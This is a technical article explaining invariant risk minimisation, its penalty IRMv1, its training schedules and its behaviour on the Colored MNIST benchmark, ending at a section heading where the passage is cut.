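# Invariant risk minimisation and its failures on Colored MNIST

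## Shortcuts, training environments and invariant prediction before 2019

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources. It aims to find features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every source, so that the model still works on data from a new one. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* and tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, where it beat ordinary training by a wide margin. It usually still scores below a model given the digits without their colours, and researchers have since proposed several explanations. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, describes the evidence for IRM over ordinary training as limited in *Against All Likelihood*.

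### Learning the background instead of the animal

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the problem with a thought experiment in which someone trains an image classifier to tell cows from camels. Most cow photographs show green pasture, and most camel photographs show desert. The classifier then fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach because it learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel".

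To see why ordinary training leads here, a few definitions help. Write X for the input (the photograph) and Y for the label (cow or camel). An environment is a data source or set of conditions with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one country's photographs. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there,

Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)],

where the loss ℓ measures how bad a prediction is, given the true label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training: pool all the training data and choose the predictor with the lowest average loss on it.

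Now suppose the photographs come in equal numbers from two countries. Cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from the other (the proportions are from Arjovsky and colleagues), and camels stand on sand just as often. A rule that uses only the background is right on 85% of the pooled pictures. Suppose also that a rule that uses only the animal's shape is right on 80% in both countries, because some animals are far away or behind a bush. ERM will rely on the background because that lowers the average loss more. In a third country, where half the cows are on beaches and half the camels are on grass, the background rule is right only half the time, while the shape rule is still right 80% of the time.

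The background is a spurious feature, an input feature whose relation to the label changes between environments. The third country provides an out-of-distribution test, an evaluation on an environment whose distribution differs from those in training. Arjovsky and colleagues aimed for low risk in the worst environment, max Rᵉ(f), where e ranges over every environment under consideration, not just the few that supplied training data.

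Reducing the training error to zero does not remove the shortcut. Lopez-Paz describes a classifier that sorts most images by colour and memorises the labels of the few cows on beaches and camels on grass in its training set. It makes no training errors but misclassifies new images of cows on beaches.

The cow example has some basis in fact. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. It tagged a cow in a pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow by the sea, the top five tags described water, beach and the absence of people, and none named an animal. This evidence is anecdotal, but they also ran a proper experiment with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new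 pictures from those locations and from nine others, with the same species throughout. The error rate was 19% at the old locations and 41% at the new ones.

Background probably doesn't explain all of the gap in error between old and new locations. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, the error rate fell to 8% at old locations and 20% at new ones, so it still more than doubled. Camera type, lighting and viewing angle also differ between locations. Which of these the classifier used hardly matters here, because none of them determines whether an animal is a coyote.

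### What shuffling destroys

In the two-country example, the shape rule scores 80% in both countries, while the background rule scores 80% in one and 90% in the other. That variation is a reason to distrust the background. If the photographs are pooled and shuffled, the variation can no longer be seen, and the shape rule scores 80% overall and the background rule 85%. Anyone with only the shuffled data would reasonably conclude that the background is the better cue.

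Shuffling is nonetheless standard practice, because most learning methods assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and shuffling makes this true. MNIST, the set of handwritten digits behind Colored MNIST, is an example. The US standards institute NIST released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high school students, whose digits were harder to recognise. An early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found a significant gap between the two sets, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025).

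The makers of MNIST wanted training and test sets that resembled each other. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed how they put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, then filled the rest of both with Census employees' digits. This gave a fair test of ordinary learning, but it removed the contrast between the two groups of writers, which could have shown which features of a handwritten 7 remain reliable when the writer changes. To recover the writers' identities, Yadav and Bottou had to match each MNIST image to its NIST original.

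A split into environments has to reflect a real difference in how the data were generated. Randomly splitting a shuffled dataset does not recover the environments, because both halves follow the same distribution.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had already turned the comparison between environments into a statistical procedure. Their setting is a table of measured variables, one of which is the target Y. They assume that some subset S of the other variables determines Y in the same way in every environment:

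Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ),

with the same function g everywhere, and with noise ε that is independent of the variables in S and has the same distribution everywhere. The other variables may change as they like. If S is the set of direct causes of Y, the assumption holds as long as nobody interferes with Y itself. A variable that is an effect of Y gives no such assurance, because a disturbance to the effect changes what it reveals about Y.

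The procedure tests whether each subset of the variables predicts Y in the same way in all environments. In the linear version, this means that the regression coefficients and the distribution of residuals (the gaps between the actual and predicted values) are the same in every environment. Several subsets may pass, particularly when the environments are similar, so the method reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

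This last step gives the method its guarantee. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the true causal set passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever it passes, it contains every variable common to all passing subsets, so the chance of naming even one false cause is at most 5%. However, the method often names few causes or none. With a single environment it names none, because the empty subset passes trivially and has no variables in common with the others. Merging two environments can shorten the list of causes that the data can identify but never lengthen it, which states more exactly what is lost by shuffling.

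Peters and colleagues tried this on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 ordinary samples as one environment and strains that each lacked a single gene as the other. They held back the deletions needed to check the results. The method proposed eight cause-and-effect pairs that could be checked this way, and six (75%) were right, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The top eight pairs from each rival method included one or two correct ones. This is a small sample, and a looser threshold for model fit gave nine correct pairs out of 21, which is still far above chance.

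Another of their examples gets its environments without an experiment. Using data on 4,739 American school pupils, they asked which of 13 attributes cause a pupil to complete a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was more or less than ten miles away. This split is safe only if the target does not affect the splitting variable, and here the distance came before the degree. Of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible subsets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Two attributes, the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree, had a clear effect across all the subsets that passed.

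This approach fails on images, partly because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. A 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digit has 784 pixels and so about 10²³⁶ subsets. A preliminary screening can cut the number of candidates (for the yeast genes, Peters and colleagues kept ten per target and tried subsets of at most three), but this is justified only if a few variables matter and the rest do not. The standard version is also linear. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) developed nonlinear versions in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, but found that these had difficulty detecting the causes when there were more than two.

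The remaining difficulty is that no subset of pixels is the right answer, so a faster search would not help. The same pixel can show grass in one photograph and part of a cow's ear in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relationships hold between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) likewise say in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that an invariant subset is an unlikely assumption for raw pixels, though it could hold for the hidden variables behind them.

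So a method for images has to construct its variables before it can compare them. A model's representation is the set of features it computes from the input before its final classifier. An invariant predictor applies to its representation a single classifier that is optimal in every environment, meaning that no other classifier on the same features would do better in any of them.

### A regression with three variables

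Even with only two inputs and no pixels, the usual training methods miss the invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with three variables:

- X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- Y equals X₁ plus fresh Gaussian noise, also with variance σ².
- X₂ equals Y plus Gaussian noise with variance 1.

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂ by least squares, using two training environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20.

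Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient equal to the covariance of X₁ and Y divided by the variance of X₁, which is σ²/σ² = 1. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives 2σ²/(2σ² + 1). Both inputs are noisy estimates of Y. X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance σ², and X₂ differs from it by noise of variance 1. Regressing on both gives the less noisy estimate more weight, with coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂.

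| Inputs | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Mean squared error (σ² = 10; 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | 10; 20 |
| X₂ only | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | 40/41 ≈ 0.976 | 0.95; 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91; 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ keeps its coefficient. It also has more than ten times the training error of the others, so nobody would choose it for its fit. (A predictor that always outputs zero is invariant too, and useless. Invariance has to come together with some predictive power.)

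Pooling the two environments in equal parts is equivalent to training at σ² = 15, so ERM gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. Arjovsky and colleagues explicitly allow an environment that fixes X₂ at a million, where the pooled rule predicts a value near 937,500 whatever Y is. Because X₂ can take any value, the error has no upper limit. The rule Ŷ = X₁ is unaffected because it doesn't use X₂.

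How much this counts against ERM depends on which test environments are allowed. If only σ² varies and X₂ still tracks Y as before, the pooled rule's error is (σ² + 225)/256, which is lower than the X₁ rule's whenever σ² exceeds about 0.88. At σ² = 0.1, the X₁ rule has the lower error, 0.10 against 0.88. The case for the invariant rule therefore depends on test environments that have very little noise or in which the link from Y to X₂ changes.

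Worst-case training, also called robust learning, minimises the largest risk among the training environments instead of the average. For a linear rule in this example, the risk never falls as σ² rises, so the environment with σ² = 20 has the largest risk and the method returns that environment's coefficients, 1/21 and 20/21. Some versions subtract a baseline from each risk to keep noisy environments from dominating. If the baseline is the variance of Y, the coefficients are 1/11 and 10/11. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, a solution of worst-case training is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. Any weighting of these two environments acts like a single environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the coefficient on X₂ never drops below 10/11.

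Researchers in domain adaptation, who try to carry a model from one data source to another, often seek a representation with the same distribution in every environment. This requirement rules out the causal variable X₁, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. It also rules out every other linear combination of X₁ and X₂ except the constant zero, because the variance of every such combination grows with σ².

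Invariant causal prediction also fails to find the solution. The residuals of the regression on X₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, which violates the method's requirement of equal noise. Given enough data, the tests reject all four subsets (neither variable, either one, or both), so the method identifies no causes, true or false. The best coefficient on X₁, however, is the same in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues built IRM on this weaker requirement, and had the model learn the representation instead of searching through subsets of given variables.

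## The 2019 method: from an invariance constraint to a gradient penalty

IRM learns a representation Φ and a classifier w together. Arjovsky and colleagues state this as a constrained problem:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

Here w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w", and arg min is the set of classifiers with the lowest risk. With equal amounts of data from each environment, the first line is just ERM. The second line is new and requires w∘Φ to be an invariant predictor.

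### Why the expected label has to match

If Φ maps many inputs to the same value h, the classifier must give them all the same output. Under squared loss, the best output is their average label, E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h]. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. With two classes coded 0 and 1, the best predicted probability of class 1 under this loss is also the average label.

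Each environment therefore has exactly one best output for h, and a single classifier can be best everywhere only if

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every h that occurs in both. The converse holds too: if the averages match, the classifier that outputs them is optimal in every environment. Kamath and colleagues write out the proof for both losses.

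In the two-country example, a representation that keeps only the background fails this test because an animal on grass is a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. One that keeps only shape passes because a cow-shaped animal is a cow 80% of the time in both countries. One that keeps both cues fails because, if the cues err independently, a cow-shaped animal on grass is a cow 94% of the time in the first country and 97% in the second.

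With squared loss or cross-entropy, the constraint excludes the rule "grass means cow" because these losses also depend on how confident the prediction is, and the right level of confidence differs between the countries. If the loss only counted mistakes, the rule would satisfy the constraint because it would be the best background rule in both countries.

The condition restricts only the average label, so the noise around that average may vary. X₁ therefore satisfies the condition in the three-variable regression, even though invariant causal prediction rejected it because of its unequal noise. For a two-class label, the average determines the whole distribution, so Lopez-Paz writes the constraint for cross-entropy as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), which means that once the features are known, the environment E carries no further information about the label.

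The condition has a gap because it applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment. If Φ keeps enough of each photograph to reveal the country, no value occurs in both countries, and the constraint excludes nothing.

### From the constraint to a penalty

The problem has two levels. Checking one candidate Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment, and any change to Φ changes all those inner problems. A neural network changes its representation at every training step, so solving the problem exactly is impractical. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty D(w, Φ, e), which measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and minimised

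Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)],

where the penalty weight λ sets how strongly the method enforces invariance against fit.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" derives D for linear classifiers under squared loss, because the best classifier then has a formula, wₑ = E[ΦᵀΦ]⁻¹E[ΦᵀY]. The obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and wₑ, but in the three-variable regression it is discontinuous at the invariant solution. Let the features be X₁ and c·X₂, and fix w = (1, 0), so the prediction is X₁. The number c controls how much of the spurious variable enters the representation, and c = 0 is the invariant solution. For any other c, however small, the best classifier undoes the scaling by giving the second feature a weight proportional to 1/c. With σ² = 10, the squared distance is about 0.83(1 + 1/c²). It grows without limit as c approaches zero but is zero at c = 0, so an optimiser that follows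 the slope would move away from the solution.

The alternative avoids the matrix inverse. The best linear classifier satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦᵀΦ]w = E[ΦᵀY], so the penalty can be the squared difference between the two sides. In this example, that penalty equals 100c².

| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Squared violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
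| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new penalty is smooth, but it can be reduced by rescaling alone. Dividing all the features by 10 and multiplying the classifier by 10 leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged, but cuts the penalty by a factor of 100. An optimiser could therefore shrink the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues prevented this by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. In principle, fixing w doesn't limit which predictors can be learned, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

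One permissible classifier is w = (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every feature but the first, so the other features can be dropped. The representation then outputs a single number, which is already the prediction, and the "classifier" multiplies it by 1.0. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this reduction loses no invariant predictor. A coefficient vector v is invariant, for some choice of features, exactly when v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment, which means that making v slightly longer or shorter does not change the risk to first order.

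This condition can be solved by hand for the three-variable regression. For the rule Ŷ = aX₁ + bX₂ it becomes

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0,

which is an ellipse in a and b for each value of σ². If the equation holds at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the bracket must be zero, so b = 0. That leaves a² = a. Only two rules pass: Ŷ = X₁ and the constant zero. The rule Ŷ = X₁ has half the risk of the constant, so the risk term selects it. Two environments are enough here to find the rule that ERM, worst-case training and invariant causal prediction all missed.

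The last step extends the penalty to other losses. Under squared loss, the violation of the normal equations is the derivative of the risk with respect to w (up to a constant factor), and a derivative exists for any smooth loss. This gives IRMv1, the practical version of the method:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1.0)²] over Φ.

If the model has several outputs, the same scalar multiplies all of them. At λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) states that most later methods also replace the two-level problem with a single-level penalty, and that such methods often fail to beat well-tuned ERM.

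### What the penalty measures

Write φ for the model's output Φ(X). With squared loss, including the customary factor of ½, the risk of the rescaled output is ½E[(wφ − Y)²]. Its derivative with respect to w is E[(wφ − Y)φ], so at w = 1 the penalty is the square of

E[(φ − Y)φ].

With cross-entropy, φ is a logit, which becomes a probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − Y, and the chain rule multiplies this by φ. The penalty is the square of

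E[(p − Y)φ].

Both expressions average the prediction error multiplied by the output. They give the rate at which the loss changes as w, the number multiplying every output in that environment, increases from 1. A negative value means larger outputs would lower the loss, so the model is underconfident there, while a positive value means it is overconfident. At zero, no rescaling lowers the loss, because the loss is convex in w and is therefore at its minimum.

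The background rule from the two-country example, trained on the pooled photographs, gives an animal on grass an 85% probability of being a cow and an animal on sand 15%. These correspond to logits of 1.73 and −1.73. In the first country the true figures are 80% and 20%, so the rule is overconfident and the derivative is +0.087. In the second country they are 90% and 10%, and the derivative is −0.087. The two derivatives cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves this rule unchanged. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, so they cannot cancel. The shape rule gives 80% in both countries, which is correct, so its penalty is zero.

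The rule's problem is poor calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 80%, the label is positive 80% of the time. Any predictor that satisfies the full IRM constraint under cross-entropy is calibrated in every training environment, since its output for each h is the true average label there. The IRMv1 penalty is a weaker check. Engineers often correct an overconfident network by temperature scaling, which multiplies all its logits by one number. A zero penalty means only that temperature scaling would not lower the loss in any training environment. The model may still be overconfident at some outputs and underconfident at others, as long as the errors balance.

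Every invariant predictor therefore passes the IRMv1 test, but a predictor can pass without being invariant. Kamath and colleagues prove the first claim by contradiction. If multiplying the output by some number c lowered the loss in one environment, then c·w would be a better classifier there than w, contradicting the assumption that w is the best.

Arjovsky and colleagues examined calibration in more detail than the penalty requires. For their Colored MNIST models, they plotted how often the label was 1 at each logit value, with a separate curve for each environment. The curves lay closer together for IRM than for ERM, but the IRM curves still separated at extreme logits. They suspect that there were too few examples there to estimate such small differences.

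Networks usually train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, which makes the penalty harder to estimate. If g is the true derivative and ĝ its estimate from one minibatch, the average of ĝ² is g² plus the variance of ĝ, so squaring the estimate would penalise even a perfectly invariant model for sampling noise. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the estimates from two independent minibatches of the same environment. The average of ĝ₁ĝ₂ is g², so this estimate is unbiased, although any single product can be negative. Their sample code shuffles each environment's examples and uses the even-numbered ones as one minibatch and the odd-numbered ones as the other.

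### Warm-up and a very large λ

IRMv1 needs an unusual training schedule. The network first trains with little or no penalty, called the warm-up, and then λ jumps to a very large value. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) lists the settings from the code that Arjovsky and colleagues released for Colored MNIST. The network has two hidden layers of 390 units and trains for about 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.000489. The penalty starts after step 190, with λ = 91,257. The code also rescales the loss to keep the gradients from exploding.

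Kamath and colleagues report that the original hyperparameters came from a random search, which would explain the odd figure. Code adapted from the release keeps λ at 1 during warm-up instead of switching the penalty off, but this makes little difference because the later values are so much larger. The example code in the 2019 paper has no warm-up. It minimises the penalty plus 0.00001 times the risk, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000.

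The three-variable regression shows why λ has to be so large. Near the invariant rule, a small weight b on the spurious variable lowers the risk in proportion to b but raises the penalty only in proportion to b⁴. The optimal b is therefore inversely proportional to the cube root of λ, so reducing it tenfold takes a λ a thousand times larger. With λ = 100,000 and the halved squared loss, IRMv1 still puts a weight of about 0.07 on X₂, compared with 0.94 for ERM.

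A λ of this size can trap the network's outputs near zero at the start of training, which is probably why warm-up helps. The shape rule, for example, is right 80% of the time, so with labels coded as +1 and −1, its best outputs under squared loss are +0.6 and −0.6. If these outputs are multiplied by a number s, the risk falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.32 as s rises from 0 to 1. The penalty is (0.36·s(s − 1))², which is zero at both ends and 0.0081 in the middle, or 739 when multiplied by λ = 91,257. A network whose outputs start near zero would have to cross this barrier to reach the right answer, and the fall in risk is far too small to offset the penalty. Along this path, the barrier appears once λ exceeds about 11. Warm-up moves the outputs away from zero before λ becomes large, but it also lets the network learn the spurious feature, which the penalty must then remove.

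*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) raised λ gradually from zero and describes this schedule as crucial for IRM to converge on coloured and textured digits. Papers agree less on the numbers. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) kept the 190-step warm-up and searched over four values of λ. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) used λ = 1,000,000, eleven times the figure in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, and attributed that value to the original work. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) began with ERM alone and then used far smaller penalties.

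| Source | Warm-up | Total training | λ after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, from the released code | 190 steps | 500 steps | 91,257 |
| *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* | 190 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, large batches | 190 epochs | 500 epochs | 1,000,000 |
| *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, small batches | 50 epochs | 200 epochs | 1,000,000 |
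| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | 400 steps | 600 steps | 50 to 5,000 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, which is a single step with full batches. The shorter warm-up for small batches did not reduce accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests that a period of plain ERM can likely replace the more delicate schedules, but presents this as an observation that still needs separate experiments.

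*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) treats the effect of the derivative inside the penalty as a continual re-weighting of the ERM gradient. Differentiating the squared term gives 2λ times the derivative times the derivative's own gradient, so after the jump each environment's contribution grows with its miscalibration and vanishes when rescaling no longer helps. The paper's simulations used λ = 100,000,000.

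### What the 2019 paper conceded

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the penalised problem is not convex, even for linear models, so the result depends on where training starts. The predictors that satisfy the penalty form several disconnected sets. In the three-variable regression, these sets are the two isolated points found above, one of which is useless.

That useless point is the null predictor, which gives the same output for every input. If that output is zero, multiplying it changes nothing, so the penalty is zero in every environment. The full IRM constraint would rule out this predictor whenever the average label is not zero, because an unrestricted classifier could do better by outputting the average. In IRMv1, only the risk term counts against it, and at λ = 91,257 that term has very little weight.

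They also concede that restricting the classifier to be linear may admit other non-invariant predictors. They argue that the risk term pushes Φ towards outputs that no classifier, linear or not, could improve. They leave open whether the two terms together rule out every non-invariant predictor, and Kamath and colleagues later found examples that they do not rule out. They also could not prove a nonlinear counterpart of their guarantee for linear data, and even that guarantee requires many environments.

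A model that is too simple causes a different failure. Suppose Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that changes between environments. X is the only cause of Y, yet the only invariant rule of the form Ŷ = aX is Ŷ = 0, because X and X² are uncorrelated. For low-capacity models, the 2019 paper suggests using cross-validation to reduce λ and falling back on ERM.

The paper gives a reason to expect ERM to do well on many ordinary tasks. When people label photographs, they base the label on the pixels, and different annotators mostly agree. The relation between the complete image and the label is then stable across environments, and a large enough model with enough varied data may learn it without any penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues expect invariance to help more when the label comes from elsewhere, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. They also mention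 small datasets, where a model tends to rely on the simplest cue available.

Apart from Colored MNIST, the evidence for the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* came from linear simulations. These enlarged the three-variable regression to ten causes and ten effects of the target, with 1,000 samples from each of three environments. Some versions included a hidden variable that influenced everything, and some mixed the inputs together so that no single input was a cause. In all eight set-ups, IRM recovered the true coefficients more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction, and in most cases its error was orders of magnitude below ERM's. These results are good evidence that the penalty works as intended when both the true rule and the model are linear, but they provide little evidence about deep networks, for which IRMv1 was designed.

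### The case for invariance in 2026

The inventors have not abandoned the idea. On a web page for the 2019 paper, last edited in April 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues say that making it work at scale is "a thorny problem" but that it is too early to give up. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz defends the general principle more than the algorithm, and applies that principle to language models.

Standard training makes a language model assign high probability to text that resembles its training data. If the data repeat often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model will learn to output that claim, and doing so satisfies the likelihood objective. A person would want to know whether encyclopaedias, newspapers and teachers agree. Lopez-Paz concludes that agreement across sources is better evidence of truth than frequency within one source. Philosophical support comes from Robert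 Nozick, who held that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer. In IRM, the training environments serve as the transformations.

Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no general recipe for deciding which transformations are admissible, and that the choice has to develop along with knowledge of the subject. This is also a practical problem for IRM, since a constraint across badly chosen environments can discard a useful feature or keep a spurious one.

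Lopez-Paz blames IRM's limited record partly on the difficulty of the two-level problem and partly on labels. A label such as "waterbird" carries only a few bits of information, and a model can produce it by detecting either the bird or the water. A language model's written reasoning may reveal which it used, if that reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. In the proposed procedure, the model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answers from each one, and then extracts what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. Developers could also train the model further on the resulting answers.

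This procedure is a sketch without experimental results. Lopez-Paz points out that one model's answers are not independent sources, so an error present throughout the training corpus would remain in the answers from every perspective. Detecting it would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments. The procedure also has no gradient penalty, so its success would not show that IRMv1 works.

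The main objection Lopez-Paz considers is that scale could make an explicit search for invariance unnecessary, because enough training data would include every correlation in every environment. Lopez-Paz replies that new environments keep appearing, so some of the data a deployed model receives will always differ from its training data. That seems right, but it shows only that models must generalise beyond their training data. Whether an explicit search for invariance achieves this better than ordinary training on more varied data is an empirical question, and the evidence on IRM so far comes largely from benchmarks such as Colored MNIST.

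## The 2019 test: Colored MNIST and the grayscale ceiling

Colored MNIST is a two-class version of MNIST with artificial colours. Arjovsky and colleagues designed it so that the right solution, reading the digit and ignoring the colour, is known in advance. In training, the colour predicts the label better than the digit does. At test time the relation between colour and label reverses, so a model that still relies on the colour loses accuracy.

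### Building the dataset

Each image gets its label and colour in three steps:

1. The digit sets a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 0.25, the preliminary label flips. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict. This probability is the label noise, α.
3. The colour copies the final label (red for 1, green for 0), except that with probability β it takes the opposite value. This probability is the colour flip rate.

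The colour flip rate is 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Red digits are therefore usually labelled 1 in training and 0 at test time. The label noise is the same in all three environments.

Images of the digit 7 have a preliminary label of 1. The table gives the percentage of them that end up with each combination of label and colour.

| Label and colour of a 7 | Training, β = 0.1 | Training, β = 0.2 | Test, β = 0.9 |
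|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, red | 67.5 | 60 | 7.5 |
| Label 1, green | 7.5 | 15 | 67.5 |
| Label 0, green | 22.5 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Label 0, red | 2.5 | 5 | 22.5 |

The colour of a green 7 suggests the label 0, while its digit suggests the label 1. At β = 0.1, 30% of the 7s are green, and 75% of those have the label 0. At β = 0.2, 35% are green, and 57% of those have the label 0. The best guess for a green 7 in training is therefore 0, which means trusting the colour over the digit.

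This happens because the colour copies the label after the noise has flipped it. If it copied the digit's class instead, it would add nothing for a model that could already read the digit, and ERM would have little reason to use it. Summaries of the benchmark sometimes blur this point. *Fishr* (2021), for example, describes green digits as having a 90% chance of being in the group 5 to 9. (It also swaps the two colours, which makes no difference.)

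According to *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), which reused the original dataset, each training environment has 25,000 images of 14 by 14 pixels, with one channel for red and one for green. The network therefore takes 392 input numbers per image. With two hidden layers of 390 units, it has about 306,000 adjustable weights, or roughly six for every training image.

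### The scores of simple rules

A rule that uses only the colour is right whenever colour and label agree, so its accuracy is 1 − β. Its accuracy is 90% and 80% in the two training environments, 85% on average, and 10% at test time. A classifier that reads every digit correctly is right whenever the label was not flipped, which is 75% of the time in every environment.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) states that, in general, colour is a stronger cue than shape whenever β is below 0.25 or above 0.75. Above 0.75, a model would have to reverse the link between colour and label to benefit. The 75% limit on test accuracy applies only to models that ignore colour, since nothing in the digit's shape reveals whether its label was flipped. A model that treated red as 0 would score 90% in the test environment, so a method that scores well above 75% there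 must be exploiting the reversal.

ERM relies on colour because of the label noise. Without the noise, a model that read the digits perfectly would score 100% in training, which would push ERM towards learning the digits. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) likewise notes that 25% noise makes shape slightly less reliable than colour in the training data, so ERM concentrates on colour and does worse than chance at test time.

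A real model also misreads some digits. If it assigns a digit to the correct group with probability r, and ignores the colour, its accuracy is

0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r.

The second term counts misread digits whose labels were flipped, since the prediction then matches the label. Each additional percentage point of digit-reading accuracy therefore raises the benchmark score by only half a point.

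### When the penalty favours the digit

With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty for these rules can be worked out by hand. Code both labels and both cues as −1 and +1, and consider a predictor that outputs +c for red and −c for green. Write ρ for the average product of colour and label, which is 1 − 2β. It equals 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. Including the factor of ½, the risk is

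½(c² − 2ρc + 1),

and the derivative inside the penalty, E[(φ − Y)φ], is c(c − ρ).

This is zero only at c = 0 and c = ρ. Since ρ is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, no nonzero c makes the penalty zero in both. For a predictor that outputs ±d according to the digit, the corresponding average is 1 − 2α = 0.5 in both environments, so setting d = 0.5 makes both penalties zero.

ERM gives the compromise value c = 0.7 for the colour predictor. The derivatives are then −0.07 and +0.07, and their squares add up to 0.0098. The table compares the two predictors in both environments.

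| Predictor | Summed risk | Summed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, c = 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.0098 |
| Digit only, d = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The colour predictor's risk is lower by 0.24. The penalty cancels this advantage when λ × 0.0098 = 0.24, so λ has to be roughly 25 before the digit wins. (Letting the colour predictor shrink c a little in response to the penalty barely changes the figure.)

The setting that Arjovsky and colleagues used, 91,257, is more than 3,600 times larger. Part of the reason is that a network does not have to choose between the two cues. Suppose it outputs a times the digit plus b times the colour. The derivative in each environment becomes

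a² + b² − 0.5a − ρb(1 − a).

For this to be zero at both values of ρ, b(1 − a) must be zero. If a = 1, the remaining terms equal 0.5 + b², which is never zero, so b has to be 0. Among weighted sums of the two cues, only the digit predictor and the constant zero pass the test exactly. (This depends on the amount of label noise, and Kamath and colleagues built counterexamples with less of it.)

At a finite λ, however, a mixture of digit and colour beats the pure digit predictor. ERM's solution is a = 0.29 and b = 0.60, and at λ = 25 its risk and weighted penalty add up to 0.53, compared with 0.75 for the digit predictor. As λ grows, the best weight on colour falls to roughly 105/λ, which is about 0.1 at λ = 1,000 and about 0.001 at λ = 91,257. A small weight is harmless here because a is near 0.5, so the prediction always follows the digit. It matters more in a real network, where the evidence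 from a badly written digit may be weak enough for a small weight on colour to change the prediction.

In theory, then, two environments and a large λ are enough to solve Colored MNIST.

### The 2019 results

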